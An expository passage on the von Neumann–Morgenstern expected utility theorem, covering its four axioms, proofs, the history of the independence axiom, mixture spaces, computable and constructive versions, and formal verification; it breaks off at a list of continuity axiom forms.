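# The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the axioms that make utilities real numbers

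## Lotteries, preferences and what the theorem says

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. It concerns gambles whose probabilities the agent knows. If an agent's preferences over such gambles satisfy four conditions, called axioms, then we can assign a number to each possible final outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average. The numbers are the agent's utilities, and the weighted average is the gamble's expected utility. Conversely, any agent who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

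Daniel Bernoulli proposed the rule in 1738, two centuries before the theorem, to explain why people would pay only a modest price for a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout. He took the utilities as given and suggested using the logarithm of the money. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern needed numerical payoffs for players who randomise their moves. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they began with preferences, which show up in choices, and derived the utilities from them.

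### Lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a possible final result. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's example, the outcomes are a glass of tea, a cup of coffee and a glass of milk. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 50% chance of tea and a 50% chance of milk. Getting tea for certain is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome. There may be infinitely many outcomes, but each lottery here gives positive probability to only finitely many.

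Mixing two lotteries gives another lottery. If p and q are lotteries and α is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)q gives p with probability α and q otherwise. Let p be the even chance of tea or milk, and let q be coffee for certain. Then ½p + ½q gives a 25% chance of tea, a 25% chance of milk and a 50% chance of coffee.

Only those final percentages count. Two coin flips and a single spin of a wheel are the same lottery if they lead to the same drinks with the same probabilities, so the theory cannot represent somebody who enjoys the suspense of the second flip. Some versions make this a separate axiom about compound lotteries. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, points out that this axiom has empirical content and that violations of it account for some of people's departures from the theory, but that it is implicit in the usual definition of a lottery. Von Neumann and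 Morgenstern acknowledged that their system could not express a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction.

The last ingredient is the preference relation ≿, where p ≿ q means that the agent regards p as at least as good as q. If p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p does not, the agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them, written p ∼ q. In the running example, tea ≻ coffee ≻ milk.

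### The four axioms

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries p and q: either p ≿ q or q ≿ p (or both). A person violates this axiom if they cannot rank tea against coffee, and still cannot after a host adds a biscuit to the tea. If they were merely indifferent, which completeness allows, the biscuit would make them prefer the tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about this axiom.

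Transitivity means that if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea violates transitivity. Completeness and transitivity together put all lotteries in a single order from worst to best, with ties allowed.

Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom, applies when p ≻ q ≻ r. It requires that there be probabilities α and β, both strictly between 0 and 1, with

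αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r.

A high enough chance of the best option therefore beats the middle one, but a low enough chance does not, so no option is infinitely better or worse than another. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* describes a person who violates this axiom. They prefer green socks to red ones, but would give up guaranteed green socks for red socks plus any chance of immortality, however small. No β is small enough to make them keep the green socks. The post concludes that such a person need not be irrational.

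The fourth axiom, independence, has caused the most argument. For all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r.

Mixing two lotteries p and q with the same third lottery r, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. If a coin gives r on tails whatever the agent does, the agent's choice matters only on heads, where it is between p and q, so the attraction of r should make no difference. The usual justification is that only one branch of a lottery can occur. Milk may improve a cup of tea, but a lottery between tea and milk never delivers both, so the milk can't improve the tea.

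A preference for fairness can violate independence. In another example from the same post, a parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son (S) and giving it to her daughter (D). If each option is mixed with D in equal parts, independence implies that ½S + ½D is as good as ½D + ½D, which is D. A parent who would rather flip a coin between the children therefore violates the axiom. The post replies that a car won by a fair toss is a different and better outcome than a car handed over by favouritism, but concedes that the theorem assumes the agent does not care where the randomness comes from.

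The theorem needs both directions of the "if and only if" in the independence axiom. Suppose a purist choosing among lotteries over tea and milk ranks certain tea above everything else and regards all the other lotteries, including certain milk, as equally good. These preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity because no three lotteries are in strictly descending order. They also satisfy one direction of independence, because if p ≿ q, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions preserves that order. But no utilities fit these preferences. Tea would need a higher utility than milk, so an even chance of tea or milk would have to beat certain milk, yet the purist ranks those two equally. The other direction of independence rules these preferences out, because it implies that if the even chance is no better than milk, then tea is no better than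 milk either.

### The statement of the theorem

A preference relation over lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a real number u(x), such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x under lottery p, and each sum runs over the outcomes. Under the uniqueness clause, another function v represents the same preferences exactly when v = au + b for some numbers a and b with a > 0. This change, called a positive affine transformation, alters the unit and the zero point but not the preferences.

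One direction of the theorem is easy to check: preferences that rank lotteries by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Let U(p) be the expected utility of p. Completeness and transitivity hold because the real numbers are totally ordered. The expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities: U(αp + (1−α)r) = αU(p) + (1−α)U(r). A utility function with this property is called linear. Independence follows because the mixture of p with r and the mixture of q with r both contain the term (1−α)U(r). Cancelling this term and dividing by α leaves a comparison of U(p) with U(q). For continuity, suppose U(p) > U(q) > U(r). The expected utility of the mixture of p and r approaches U(p) as α approaches 1 and U(r) as α approaches 0, so it is above U(q) for α close enough to 1 and below U(q) for α close enough to 0.

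The main part of the theorem is the other direction, from the axioms to the numbers. The proof assigns each outcome a utility by finding an equally good gamble between something better and something worse.

If the utilities are 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for milk, a 70% chance of tea with a 30% chance of milk has expected utility 0.7, so the agent chooses it over certain coffee. A 50% chance of each has expected utility 0.5, so the agent chooses the coffee. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives 15 for tea, 11 for coffee and 5 for milk. The expected utilities of the two gambles become 12 and 10, so the agent makes the same choices.

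### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists of the 1940s had reason to be surprised by this. From the start of the century, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto had argued that choices are the only secure basis for talk about utility, and choices seem to reveal only an order. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains their challenge with the same drinks. If you choose tea when you could have had coffee, tea has more utility for you, but no such choice could reveal that it has twice as much. Utility of this kind is ordinal, which means that any numbers in the right order represent it equally well. If the numbers are positive, one may square them or take their logarithms, since neither changes the order.

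Lotteries remove that freedom. Squaring the utilities above leaves tea at 1 and milk at 0 but lowers coffee to 0.36. The drinks keep their order, but the even chance of tea or milk, which still has an expected value of 0.5, now beats coffee instead of losing to it. The squared numbers therefore describe an agent with different preferences. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, called utility "measurable" in the sense that it is a quantity whose expectation the rational man maximises. A year later Marschak explained that all the admissible utility functions must be linear transforms of one another, because otherwise the advice to maximise expected utility gives inconsistent results. Utility that is fixed to this degree is called cardinal.

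Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with temperature. When people could only tell warmer from colder, any scale that rose with warmth was as good as any other. Thermometers narrowed the choice to scales like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ only in their unit and zero. If one rise in temperature is twice as large as another on one of these scales, it is twice as large on all of them, but it makes no sense to call one day twice as warm as another. Physicists later found an absolute zero for temperature. The theorem doesn't provide one for utility, but it does fix the utility scale up to the choice of unit and zero. In the example, the step from coffee to tea is two thirds of the step from milk to coffee on every permitted scale, while "tea has twice the utility of coffee" is still meaningless, as the ordinalists said.

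### What the numbers do not mean

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare the two steps by offering the drinker either coffee or a glass that a chance device will fill with tea or milk at even odds. If the drinker takes the coffee, u(coffee) is more than halfway from u(milk) to u(tea), so the step from milk to coffee is the larger one. The example makes it tempting to read the steps as strengths of desire, and some prominent economists concluded that the drinker's preference for coffee over milk is more intense than the preference for tea over coffee.

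Mongin reports that the "measurability controversy" of the 1950s mostly went against this reading, and the objection seems right. The choice shows how the drinker treats a gamble. Measuring intensity requires a further axiom, that comparisons of intensity are meaningful, and those comparisons then produce their own utility function. The four axioms don't guarantee that this function agrees with u. A drinker might feel that the two steps are equal and still take the coffee, out of a dislike of leaving drinks to chance. The economist John Harsanyi continued to defend the older reading, and Mongin notes that Harsanyi needed it for his attempt to connect expected utility with utilitarianism.

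Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also differs from welfare. Outcomes can include anything an agent cares about, including what happens to strangers, so an agent who gives up comfort for somebody else's sake is still maximising u. According to the forum post, it is therefore a contradiction to talk of sacrificing one's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for others, although people often sacrifice their welfare.

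The theorem also doesn't justify comparing utilities between people. Suppose Ann's utilities are 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and Ben's are 0 for tea and 0.8 for coffee. Tea then has the higher total, 1 to 0.8. But utilities of 0 and 8 describe Ben's preferences just as well, and with those coffee has the higher total. A convention can remove the ambiguity, such as giving everyone's utilities the same mean and variance. The post proposes this for group decisions as a way to share out power over the decision, not to equalise wellbeing.

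The theorem also does not imply that agents calculate, only that a utility function exists, which they may never have heard of. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Other evidence is needed to tell whether anything in the mind corresponds to this function. According to *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023), this is one of the questions on which there is often still no consensus.

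The theorem's conclusion applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, and there may be no such people. Economists have used the theorem both to describe behaviour and to prescribe it, and the two uses need different support. The descriptive use ran into trouble early. Around 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which most of the people he asked picked a combination that no utility function allows.

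### The missing axiom

The 1944 book does not list independence among its axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added a correct proof of the theorem in an appendix to the second edition of 1947. Theَ conclusion fails without independence, so the axioms must assume it implicitly, but its apparent absence confused readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, reconstruct how the assumption entered the axioms and how people found it.

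The "utilities" in the book's axioms are not yet numbers. They are abstract objects, and they correspond one to one with indifference classes, where the class of a lottery p contains every lottery exactly as good as p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern observed that one can mix lotteries, and inferred that one can equally mix the utilities attached to them, "whatever they may be". That inference is where the axiom hides. To mix two classes, one takes a lottery from each, mixes those, and looks up the class of the result. The answer is definite only if it does not matter which lotteries one took. In symbols, whenever p ∼ p′,

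αp + (1−α)q ∼ αp′ + (1−α)q.

This is independence, stated for indifference. With suitable ordering and continuity conditions it is as strong as the version for ≿. (The continuity axiom above is too weak for that, as the tea purist shows.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the step by analogy with physics. If two objects are joined together, replacing the first with another of equal mass does not change their combined mass, so it makes sense to add masses. Fishburn and Wakker reply that experiments have confirmed this for masses, but that much of the experimental evidence on preferences is evidence against the corresponding assumption.

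Norman Dalkey may have been the first to see all this. In a 1949 paper, he wrote that reading utilities as indifference classes would strictly require an additional axiom, and he stated it. Few people noticed. Herman Rubin had the "if and only if" form in a working paper the same year. The axiom first appeared in print in April 1950, in two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Independence is the fourth postulate in Marschak's paper. The other paper was *The Bargaining Problem*, in which Nash needed utilities for a theory of how two people divide a gain. His version lets one substitute a prospect for an equally desirable one in any ranking. Neither Marschak nor Nash claimed to have invented the condition or cited a source for it.

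Marschak worked among people who were discussing the subject. Whether Nash got the idea from them is less certain. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) argue from letters and personal communications that he probably found it alone. Their *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence* includes a 1992 letter in which the economist Paul Samuelson calls Nash "a loner" and says he knows of no influences on him. The letter alone is weak evidence, because Samuelson was writing four decades later and did not remember Nash being involved with independence at all.

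Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that Samuelson began as a severe critic of expected utility and was writing against it in the spring of 1950. That year he exchanged letters with the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that a weaker condition was enough to yield expected utility, and Samuelson persuaded Savage that the full independence axiom was necessary. Savage in turn persuaded Samuelson that independence was a reasonable requirement, at first with an argument about bets that guarantee a loss. Samuelson later found a reason he liked better in the "magic words" *mutually exclusive*, which were already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

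In 1952, Edmond Malinvaud explained why von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms did not include independence. They had mixed indifference classes where others mixed lotteries, and mixing classes already assumes independence. In the preface to their third edition, a year later, they remarked that their choice of "natural operations" already covered what was relevant in the "Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'", and they did not add it to the list.

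## How the proof turns preferences into numbers

The proof compares each outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes available. An outcome's utility is the probability of getting the best outcome in the gamble that is exactly as good as the outcome itself. The version below is for finitely many outcomes.

### Building the scale

The proof starts with a best outcome t (for "top") and a worst outcome w, which exist because completeness and transitivity put the finite list of outcomes in order. If t and w are equally good, then so are all the outcomes and, by independence, all the lotteries, so a utility of 0 for everything represents the preferences. The rest of the proof covers the other case, t ≻ w. In the running example, t is tea and w is milk.

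G(α) denotes the gamble αt + (1−α)w. These gambles form a scale from G(0), which is w for certain, to G(1), which is t for certain. A greater chance of the best outcome, t, must make a gamble better, so if α > β, then G(α) ≻ G(β). This property is called monotonicity. *Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists it as an axiom, but it follows from independence.

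Because independence is an "if and only if" condition, it holds for strict preference too: if p ≻ q, mixing each with the same r in the same proportion leaves the first strictly better. Mixing t and w each with w therefore shows that G(α) ≻ w for every α above 0, which is the case β = 0. Now let β lie strictly between 0 and α. To turn G(α) into G(β), keep it with probability β/α and hand over w otherwise. (A 70% chance of tea becomes a 50% chance if the host keeps the gamble with probability 5/7 and serves milk otherwise.) Compare:

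G(β) = (β/α)G(α) + (1−β/α)w

G(α) = (β/α)G(α) + (1−β/α)G(α)

The two lines differ only in the last ingredient. Since G(α) ≻ w, independence gives G(α) ≻ G(β).

The next step is to find, for any outcome x, such as coffee, the mark that is exactly as good. If x is as good as t, the mark is 1, and if x is as good as w, it is 0. Otherwise t ≻ x ≻ w, so the agent prefers x when α is 0 and the gamble when α is 1. By monotonicity and transitivity, an agent who prefers the gamble at one value of α prefers it at every higher value. The real numbers have no gaps, so there is a flip point α\*, with x better than every mark below it and worse than every mark above it.

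Continuity and completeness imply that the agent is indifferent between x and G(α\*), the gamble at the flip point. If G(α\*) ≻ x, then G(α\*) ≻ x ≻ w, so by continuity some mixture of G(α\*) and w is still better than x. But that mixture is a mark below α\*, where the agent prefers x. If instead x ≻ G(α\*), then t ≻ x ≻ G(α\*), so some mixture of t and G(α\*) is still worse than x. But that mixture is a mark above α\*, where the agent prefers the gamble. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so by completeness x ∼ G(α\*). By monotonicity, no other mark is exactly as good as x, so we define u(x) = α\*.

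Without continuity, an outcome can have a flip point but no gamble that is exactly as good. This happens with the person who would give up green socks for red ones plus any chance of immortality. Let t be red socks with immortality, and w be red socks alone. The flip point for green socks is 0, but G(0) is just red socks, which are worse than green, and G(p) is better than green for every p above 0. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* finds the flip point without continuity, by repeatedly dividing the range of probabilities, and then takes exact indifference at that point as its continuity axiom.

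### From outcomes to lotteries

Suppose a lottery p gives the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Since x₁ is exactly as good as G(u(x₁)), independence lets us swap one for the other inside p without making the lottery better or worse. Swap the remaining outcomes in the same way, one at a time. By transitivity, the lottery at the end is as good as p. Only t and w are left in it, and the total probability of t is

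U(p) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

So p ∼ G(U(p)). The weighted average U(p) is the chance of getting the best outcome once all the swaps are done, and the proof reaches it without assuming it as a rule for making decisions. We can add the chances up because lotteries with the same final percentages are the same lottery.

Every lottery now matches a mark on the scale, and monotonicity orders the marks. It follows by transitivity that p ≿ q exactly when U(p) ≥ U(q), as the theorem states.

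Suppose, for example, that coffee ∼ 0.6 tea + 0.4 milk, so that u(coffee) = 0.6, and that the agent must choose between two lotteries.

| Lottery | Chance of tea after swapping the coffee | Chance of milk after swapping the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 tea + 0.5 coffee + 0.3 milk | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50 |
| 0.9 coffee + 0.1 milk | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 |

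The agent prefers the second lottery, even though it never delivers tea, because u(coffee) is above 0.5. If u(coffee) were 0.5, both lotteries would have an expected utility of 0.45, and if it were lower, the agent would prefer the first.

### Uniqueness

Let v be another function whose expected values represent the same preferences. If the agent is indifferent between everything, u and v are both constant and differ only by a constant. Otherwise v(t) > v(w). For each outcome x, the agent is indifferent between x and G(u(x)), so v must give them the same expected value:

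v(x) = u(x)v(t) + (1−u(x))v(w) = [v(t) − v(w)]u(x) + v(w).

This is a positive affine transformation of u, with v(t) − v(w) as the unit and v(w) as the zero point. The numbers we choose for the best and worst outcomes determine all the others, which is why coffee had to get 11 in the earlier example once tea had 15 and milk had 5. Conversely, every positive affine transformation of u keeps the expected values in the same order.

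### When nothing is best or worst

If the outcomes are sums of money and more is always better, there is no best outcome to serve as t. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild sketches the usual remedy, from a 1970 textbook by Peter Fishburn. Fishburn chooses any two lotteries r and s with s ≻ r, gives r the value 0 and s the value 1, and extends the scale past both ends.

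A lottery ranked between r and s gets its value as before. If p is better than s, there is a probability γ at which s ∼ γp + (1−γ)r. A linear function v must then satisfy 1 = γv(p), so v(p) = 1/γ. If p is worse than r, there is a probability δ at which r ∼ (1−δ)p + δs. Then 0 = (1−δ)v(p) + δ, so v(p) = −δ/(1−δ). With milk still at 0 and tea at 1, champagne gets 4 if tea is as good as a 25% chance of champagne and a 75% chance of milk. Dishwater gets −2 if milk is as good as a 1/3 chance of dishwater and a 2/3 chance of tea.

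We still need a single scale that works for every comparison. For any two lotteries, we can choose end points that have both lotteries, as well as r and s, between them. On that stretch, the earlier argument produces a linear function, which we can rescale so that r gets 0 and s gets 1. A lottery that lies in two such stretches gets the same value on both, because the equations above determine that value.

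### Mixture spaces

Very little of this depends on what a lottery is, as long as one can mix lotteries. Herstein and Milnor (1953), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility*, turned that observation into a more general theorem. A mixture space (or mixture set) is any non-empty set with an operation that takes two elements x and y and a number λ from 0 to 1, and returns an element of the set, written λx + (1−λ)y. The operation must obey three rules:

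1x + 0y = x

λx + (1−λ)y = (1−λ)y + λx

μ[λx + (1−λ)y] + (1−μ)y = μλx + (1−μλ)y

A mixture that is all x is just x, and the order of the ingredients makes no difference. The third rule covers adding more of one ingredient to a mixture that already contains it, as when the host turned a 70% chance of tea into a 50% chance. The plus signs are only notation, since the elements need not be things that can be added.

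Herstein and Milnor proved that a complete and transitive preference relation on a mixture space has a linear utility function exactly when it satisfies their versions of independence and continuity. Their independence axiom is weak because it covers only indifference and even mixtures. It requires that if p ∼ p′, then ½p + ½q ∼ ½p′ + ½q. Their continuity axiom is stronger than the one in this report. For any p, q and r, the set of α at which αp + (1−α)q ≿ r and the set at which r ≿ αp + (1−α)q must both be closed, meaning that each contains its own limits.

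The tea purist, who likes certain tea best and ranks all other lotteries equal, passes this independence test but fails continuity. This is because the purist finds certain milk at least as good as any mixture of tea and milk in which the chance of tea is below 1, but worse than certain tea.

The general theorem helps in a few ways. Earlier treatments needed a notion of closeness between lotteries, whereas Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom concerns only sets of numbers between 0 and 1. They also allowed infinitely many outcomes. And their approach separates two things that the finite proof delivers together, a linear value for each lottery and the formula for expected utility. To get the formula, let u(x) be the value of the lottery that gives x for certain. Applying linearity repeatedly then produces the usual sum for any lottery with finitely many possible outcomes. (Lotteries with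 infinitely many need further assumptions.)

Some mixture spaces look nothing like a set of lotteries. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, describes one with three elements that behave as in rock-paper-scissors. Every genuine mixture of x and y is y, of y and z is z, and of z and x is x. All three rules hold, and the theorem is true but nearly trivial, because a linear function has to give the three elements the same value. Mongin shows that two extra conditions exclude such cases. Mixing two different elements with the same third one, in the same proportion, must give different results, and regrouping a three-part mixture must not change the result.

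Without the regrouping condition, the axioms contain only part of the assumption that compound lotteries reduce to their final percentages. Put drinks in place of Mongin's dollar prizes, and consider

¼ milk + ¾(⅓ tea + ⅔ coffee) and ¼ tea + ¾(⅓ milk + ⅔ coffee).

Both lotteries give a 25% chance of tea, a 50% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of milk, but the three rules do not make them the same lottery. An agent who satisfies Herstein and Milnor's axioms is still indifferent between them, because a linear function gives both the same value. Mongin had not seen anyone point out that the theorem needs only part of the reduction assumption, but doubted that this adds much. A theory that assumes only that part builds everything from two-part mixtures and can't describe a single spin of a wheel with three prizes.

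### Finding α

The proof shows that the right α exists without giving its value. Suppose an observer wants to know u(coffee) and can offer the drinker choices. The drinker takes coffee over a 50% chance of tea but prefers a 75% chance of tea to coffee, so α is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further question can halve that range, and ten questions in all narrow it to about a thousandth wide. But no finite number of such choices can show that α is exactly 0.6. And if an offered chance happens to equal α, a drinker who answers only on noticing a difference may never answer.

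Lopez-Wild notes that the standard proof relies on a continuity argument at this point and does not construct α. An economist who wants to predict choices needs the utility function, so Lopez-Wild asks when a computer could work it out from the preferences. The answer uses only strict preferences, and nobody has to confirm that the agent is indifferent between two options. If u(x) is less than some fraction q, the agent strictly prefers G(q) to x, and a search for strict preferences will eventually find this. If u(x) is greater than q, the search will eventually find that the agent strictly prefers x to G(q). Running the searches for many fractions at once narrows the range that contains u(x) as much as one likes.

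Lopez-Wild's theorem requires continuous preferences and an algorithm that can list everything strictly better and everything strictly worse than any given simple lottery. (A simple lottery has finitely many outcomes, drawn from a fixed countable list, with fractions as probabilities.) A computable utility function then exists, and any other computable one differs from it only by a computable unit and zero point. The algorithm requirement excludes some agents even when there are only three drinks. If u(coffee) is a number that no program can compute, the agent still satisfies all four axioms, but no program can list the agent's strict preferences. Lopez-Wild proves the converse, that a computable utility function yields preferences of this kind, only for computably compact outcome spaces, and leaves the general case open.

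Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, holds the proof to the stricter standard of constructive mathematics, which accepts "A or not A" only when there is a way to establish one or the other. The proof above uses a statement of this form at the start, when it separates the case where t and w are equally good from the case where t is better.

In Prasad's model, the lotteries and preferences can depend on a quantity that the agent can measure only to within an interval. Suppose p is better if the quantity is below 1 and q is better if it is above 1. If it is exactly 1, every interval the agent can narrow it down to has values on both sides, so the agent can never assert that either lottery is better. The agent isn't indifferent, because indifference requires that neither lottery be better on any part of the interval. The agent can't rank the lotteries because it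 lacks information, unlike the drinker who knows all about tea and coffee and still can't rank them.

Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy constructive versions of the axioms but have no continuous utility function. The problem occurs at points where the agent can't compare any two lotteries. A condition called minimal comparability fixes this by requiring that, around every point, either some lottery is definitely better than another or the agent is definitely indifferent between all of them. This gives a utility function around each point, and a slightly stronger condition joins these into a single function. With these conditions added, however, the theorem is no longer an equivalence. Assuming "A or not A" for every statement restores the classical theorem and removes the points where the agent can't compare lotteries.

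### Machine-checked proofs

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, formalised the classical theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their proof covers both directions for finitely many outcomes. They introduce assumptions only as they need them, proving monotonicity from the ordering axioms and independence, then adding finiteness to get a best and a worst outcome, and continuity to get α. Like the textbook, they state continuity as exact indifference. Their utility function uses an operator that picks some α with the right property but gives no method for calculating it.

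Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a proof in another checker, Lean 4, as a foundation for AI alignment and other applications. But the continuity axiom in the code is wrong. It requires that whenever p ≿ q ≿ r and p ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q. If q is p, then some mixture of p with the worse lottery r must be better than p itself, which contradicts a result about mixtures that Li proves from the other axioms. Therefore, only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the axioms as coded, and for that agent the theorem is trivial. Li's code also has a placeholder where a program for extracting utilities should go. It returns 0 for every outcome, which is correct for the indifferent agent.

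Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms it is given, but somebody still has to check that those axioms are the intended ones. The continuity axiom should apply only when both preferences are strict, p ≻ q ≻ r. This restriction is easy to miss, and the version that Lopez-Wild prints also omits it.

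## Why the numbers are real: what each axiom contributes

The proof above uses the four axioms together, so it is hard to tell which makes the utilities real numbers and which makes them expectations. A second proof separates the axioms' roles by working with differences between lotteries and adding the axioms one at a time. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) uses this method for agents who may violate completeness and continuity.

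### Differences between lotteries

A lottery over the three drinks is a list of probabilities, in the order tea, coffee, milk. Certain coffee is (0, 1, 0), and an even chance of tea or milk is (½, 0, ½). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (−½, 1, −½), which is the change in probabilities when the drinker trades the gamble for the coffee. The entries of any such difference add up to 0, because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1.

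Conversely, every list of numbers that adds up to 0 is a multiple of a difference between two lotteries. For instance, (−3, 1, 2) is 3 times (0, ⅓, ⅔) − (1, 0, 0). These lists form a vector space, which means adding two of them, or multiplying one by a real number, gives another list that adds up to 0. With three drinks, any two entries determine the third, so the space is a plane, and in general it has n − 1 dimensions for n outcomes.

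### Independence: only the direction counts

Independence implies that a preference between two lotteries depends only on the direction of their difference. Let p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) be lotteries over tea, coffee and milk. Both give at least a 30% chance of tea, 30% of coffee and 20% of milk, so they share 80% of their probability. In the other 20%, p gives tea and q gives milk. By independence, the shared part doesn't affect the preference, so p ≿ q exactly when tea ≿ milk. The difference p − q is (0.2, 0, −0.2), which points the same way as tea minus milk, (1, 0, −1).

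We can remove the shared part of any two lotteries like this. What remains of p is the positive part of p − q, and what remains of q is the negative part, each scaled up to a total probability of 1. If two pairs of lotteries have differences in the same direction, they leave the same remainders, so the agent must rank both pairs the same way.

McCarthy and colleagues prove this for any convex set (one that contains all mixtures of its members), where there may be no outcomes to cancel. Suppose p − q = λ(s − t) for some positive λ, and s ≿ t. Rearranging gives p + λt = q + λs, and dividing by 1 + λ turns both sides into mixtures, which must be the same member of the set. Independence implies that replacing s with t in the right-hand mixture can't improve it. So p mixed with t is at least as good as q mixed with t in the same proportion, and applying independence again gives p ≿ q.

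We can now rank a change without saying which lottery it starts from. We write v ≿ 0, meaning the change v is at least as good as no change, if v is a positive multiple of some p − q with p ≿ q. We write v ≿ w if v − w ≿ 0.

### Transitivity and completeness: a single order

Transitivity allows us to add changes. Suppose p ≿ q and s ≿ t. By independence,

½p + ½s ≿ ½q + ½s ≿ ½q + ½t.

By transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last, and the difference between them is half of (p − q) + (s − t). If two changes are each at least as good as no change, then so is their sum. The drinker who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea breaks this rule. For this drinker, going from milk to coffee and going from coffee to tea are both improvements, but their sum, going from milk to tea, is a loss.

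Completeness adds that every change v satisfies v ≿ 0 or −v ≿ 0. This puts all the changes in one order, possibly with ties. A comparison still holds if we add the same change to both sides or multiply both sides by the same positive number.

The next step merges the ties by treating two changes as equal if the agent is indifferent between them. A drinker who finds coffee as good as a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of milk is indifferent to the change (0.6, −1, 0.4) in the probabilities of tea, coffee and milk, and to all its multiples. If we draw the lotteries over the three drinks as points in a triangle, this drinker's indifference classes are parallel lines in that direction. Merging shrinks each line to a point, and the plane of changes becomes a line.

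### Continuity: no infinite ratios

The first three axioms don't guarantee that merging leaves only one dimension. If someone would give up green socks for any chance of immortality, gaining immortality and gaining green socks remain separate dimensions, because every positive multiple of gaining immortality, however small, is better than gaining green socks.

McCarthy and colleagues call one improvement infinitely larger than another if an arbitrarily small chance of the first outweighs an almost certain loss of the second. Continuity rules this out because it implies that, for any two improvements v and w, v ≻ εw for some positive ε. *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola, 2017) shows that this condition is equivalent to continuity, given independence and transitivity.

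To derive the condition from the axiom, let v = p − q and w = s − t. The lotteries ½p + ½s, ½q + ½s and ½q + ½t are in strictly descending order of preference. By continuity, we can mix a small probability ε of the worst into the best and still have something better than the middle one. Subtracting the middle lottery from that mixture gives ½[(1 − ε)v − εw], so (1 − ε)v − εw is an improvement.

Now choose any improvement e as the unit, and let v be any change. Let r be the least upper bound of the numbers a for which v ≿ ae. This bound exists because, without infinite ratios, v can't be above or below every multiple of e. If v were better than re, then v − re ≻ εe for some positive ε, so v would also be better than (r + ε)e, and r would be too small. If v were worse than re, the same reasoning shows that r would be too large. By completeness, v ∼ re.

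So after merging, every change is a multiple of e, and the space of changes is a copy of the real line. To get a utility function, fix a starting lottery and let U(p) be the number of units in the change from that lottery to p. This function is linear, because the change from the starting lottery to a mixture is the same mixture of the changes to its ingredients. If the starting lottery is milk and the unit is the change from milk to tea, the drinker's utilities are again 1 for tea, 0.6 for coffee and 0 for milk. The choice of starting lottery and unit is the freedom that the uniqueness clause describes. (If the agent has no improvements at all, everything merges into a single point and the utility is constant.)

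### Hölder's theorem

The last step is a case of Otto Hölder's more general theorem about ordered groups. A group, for this purpose, is a set whose elements we can add and subtract. A totally ordered group is Archimedean if enough copies of any positive element, however small, add up to more than any other element. The theorem, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Archimedean group*, is that a totally ordered group is Archimedean if and only if it is a copy of a subgroup of the real numbers under addition, in their usual order.

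The proof measures each element a against a fixed positive element e. For each whole number n, if m copies of e fit into n copies of a but m + 1 do not, then the size of a in units of e is at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n. As n grows, these fractions close in on a single real number. PlanetMath's *proof of embedding theorem for ordered abelian groups of rank one* defines this number with a Dedekind cut, which divides the fractions into those below the number and those above it.

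Hölder's theorem explains why utilities are real numbers. If we can add and compare values, and none is infinitely larger than another, then they fit inside the real numbers. We would need a larger number system only if some values were infinitely larger than others. The theorem also doesn't require that we can multiply values by every real number, so it still applies even if some probabilities are unavailable.

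### Forms of continuity

Four versions of the continuity axiom are in common use:

- The Archimedean form, which is the axiom used so far: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then q lies strictly between two mixtures of p and r.
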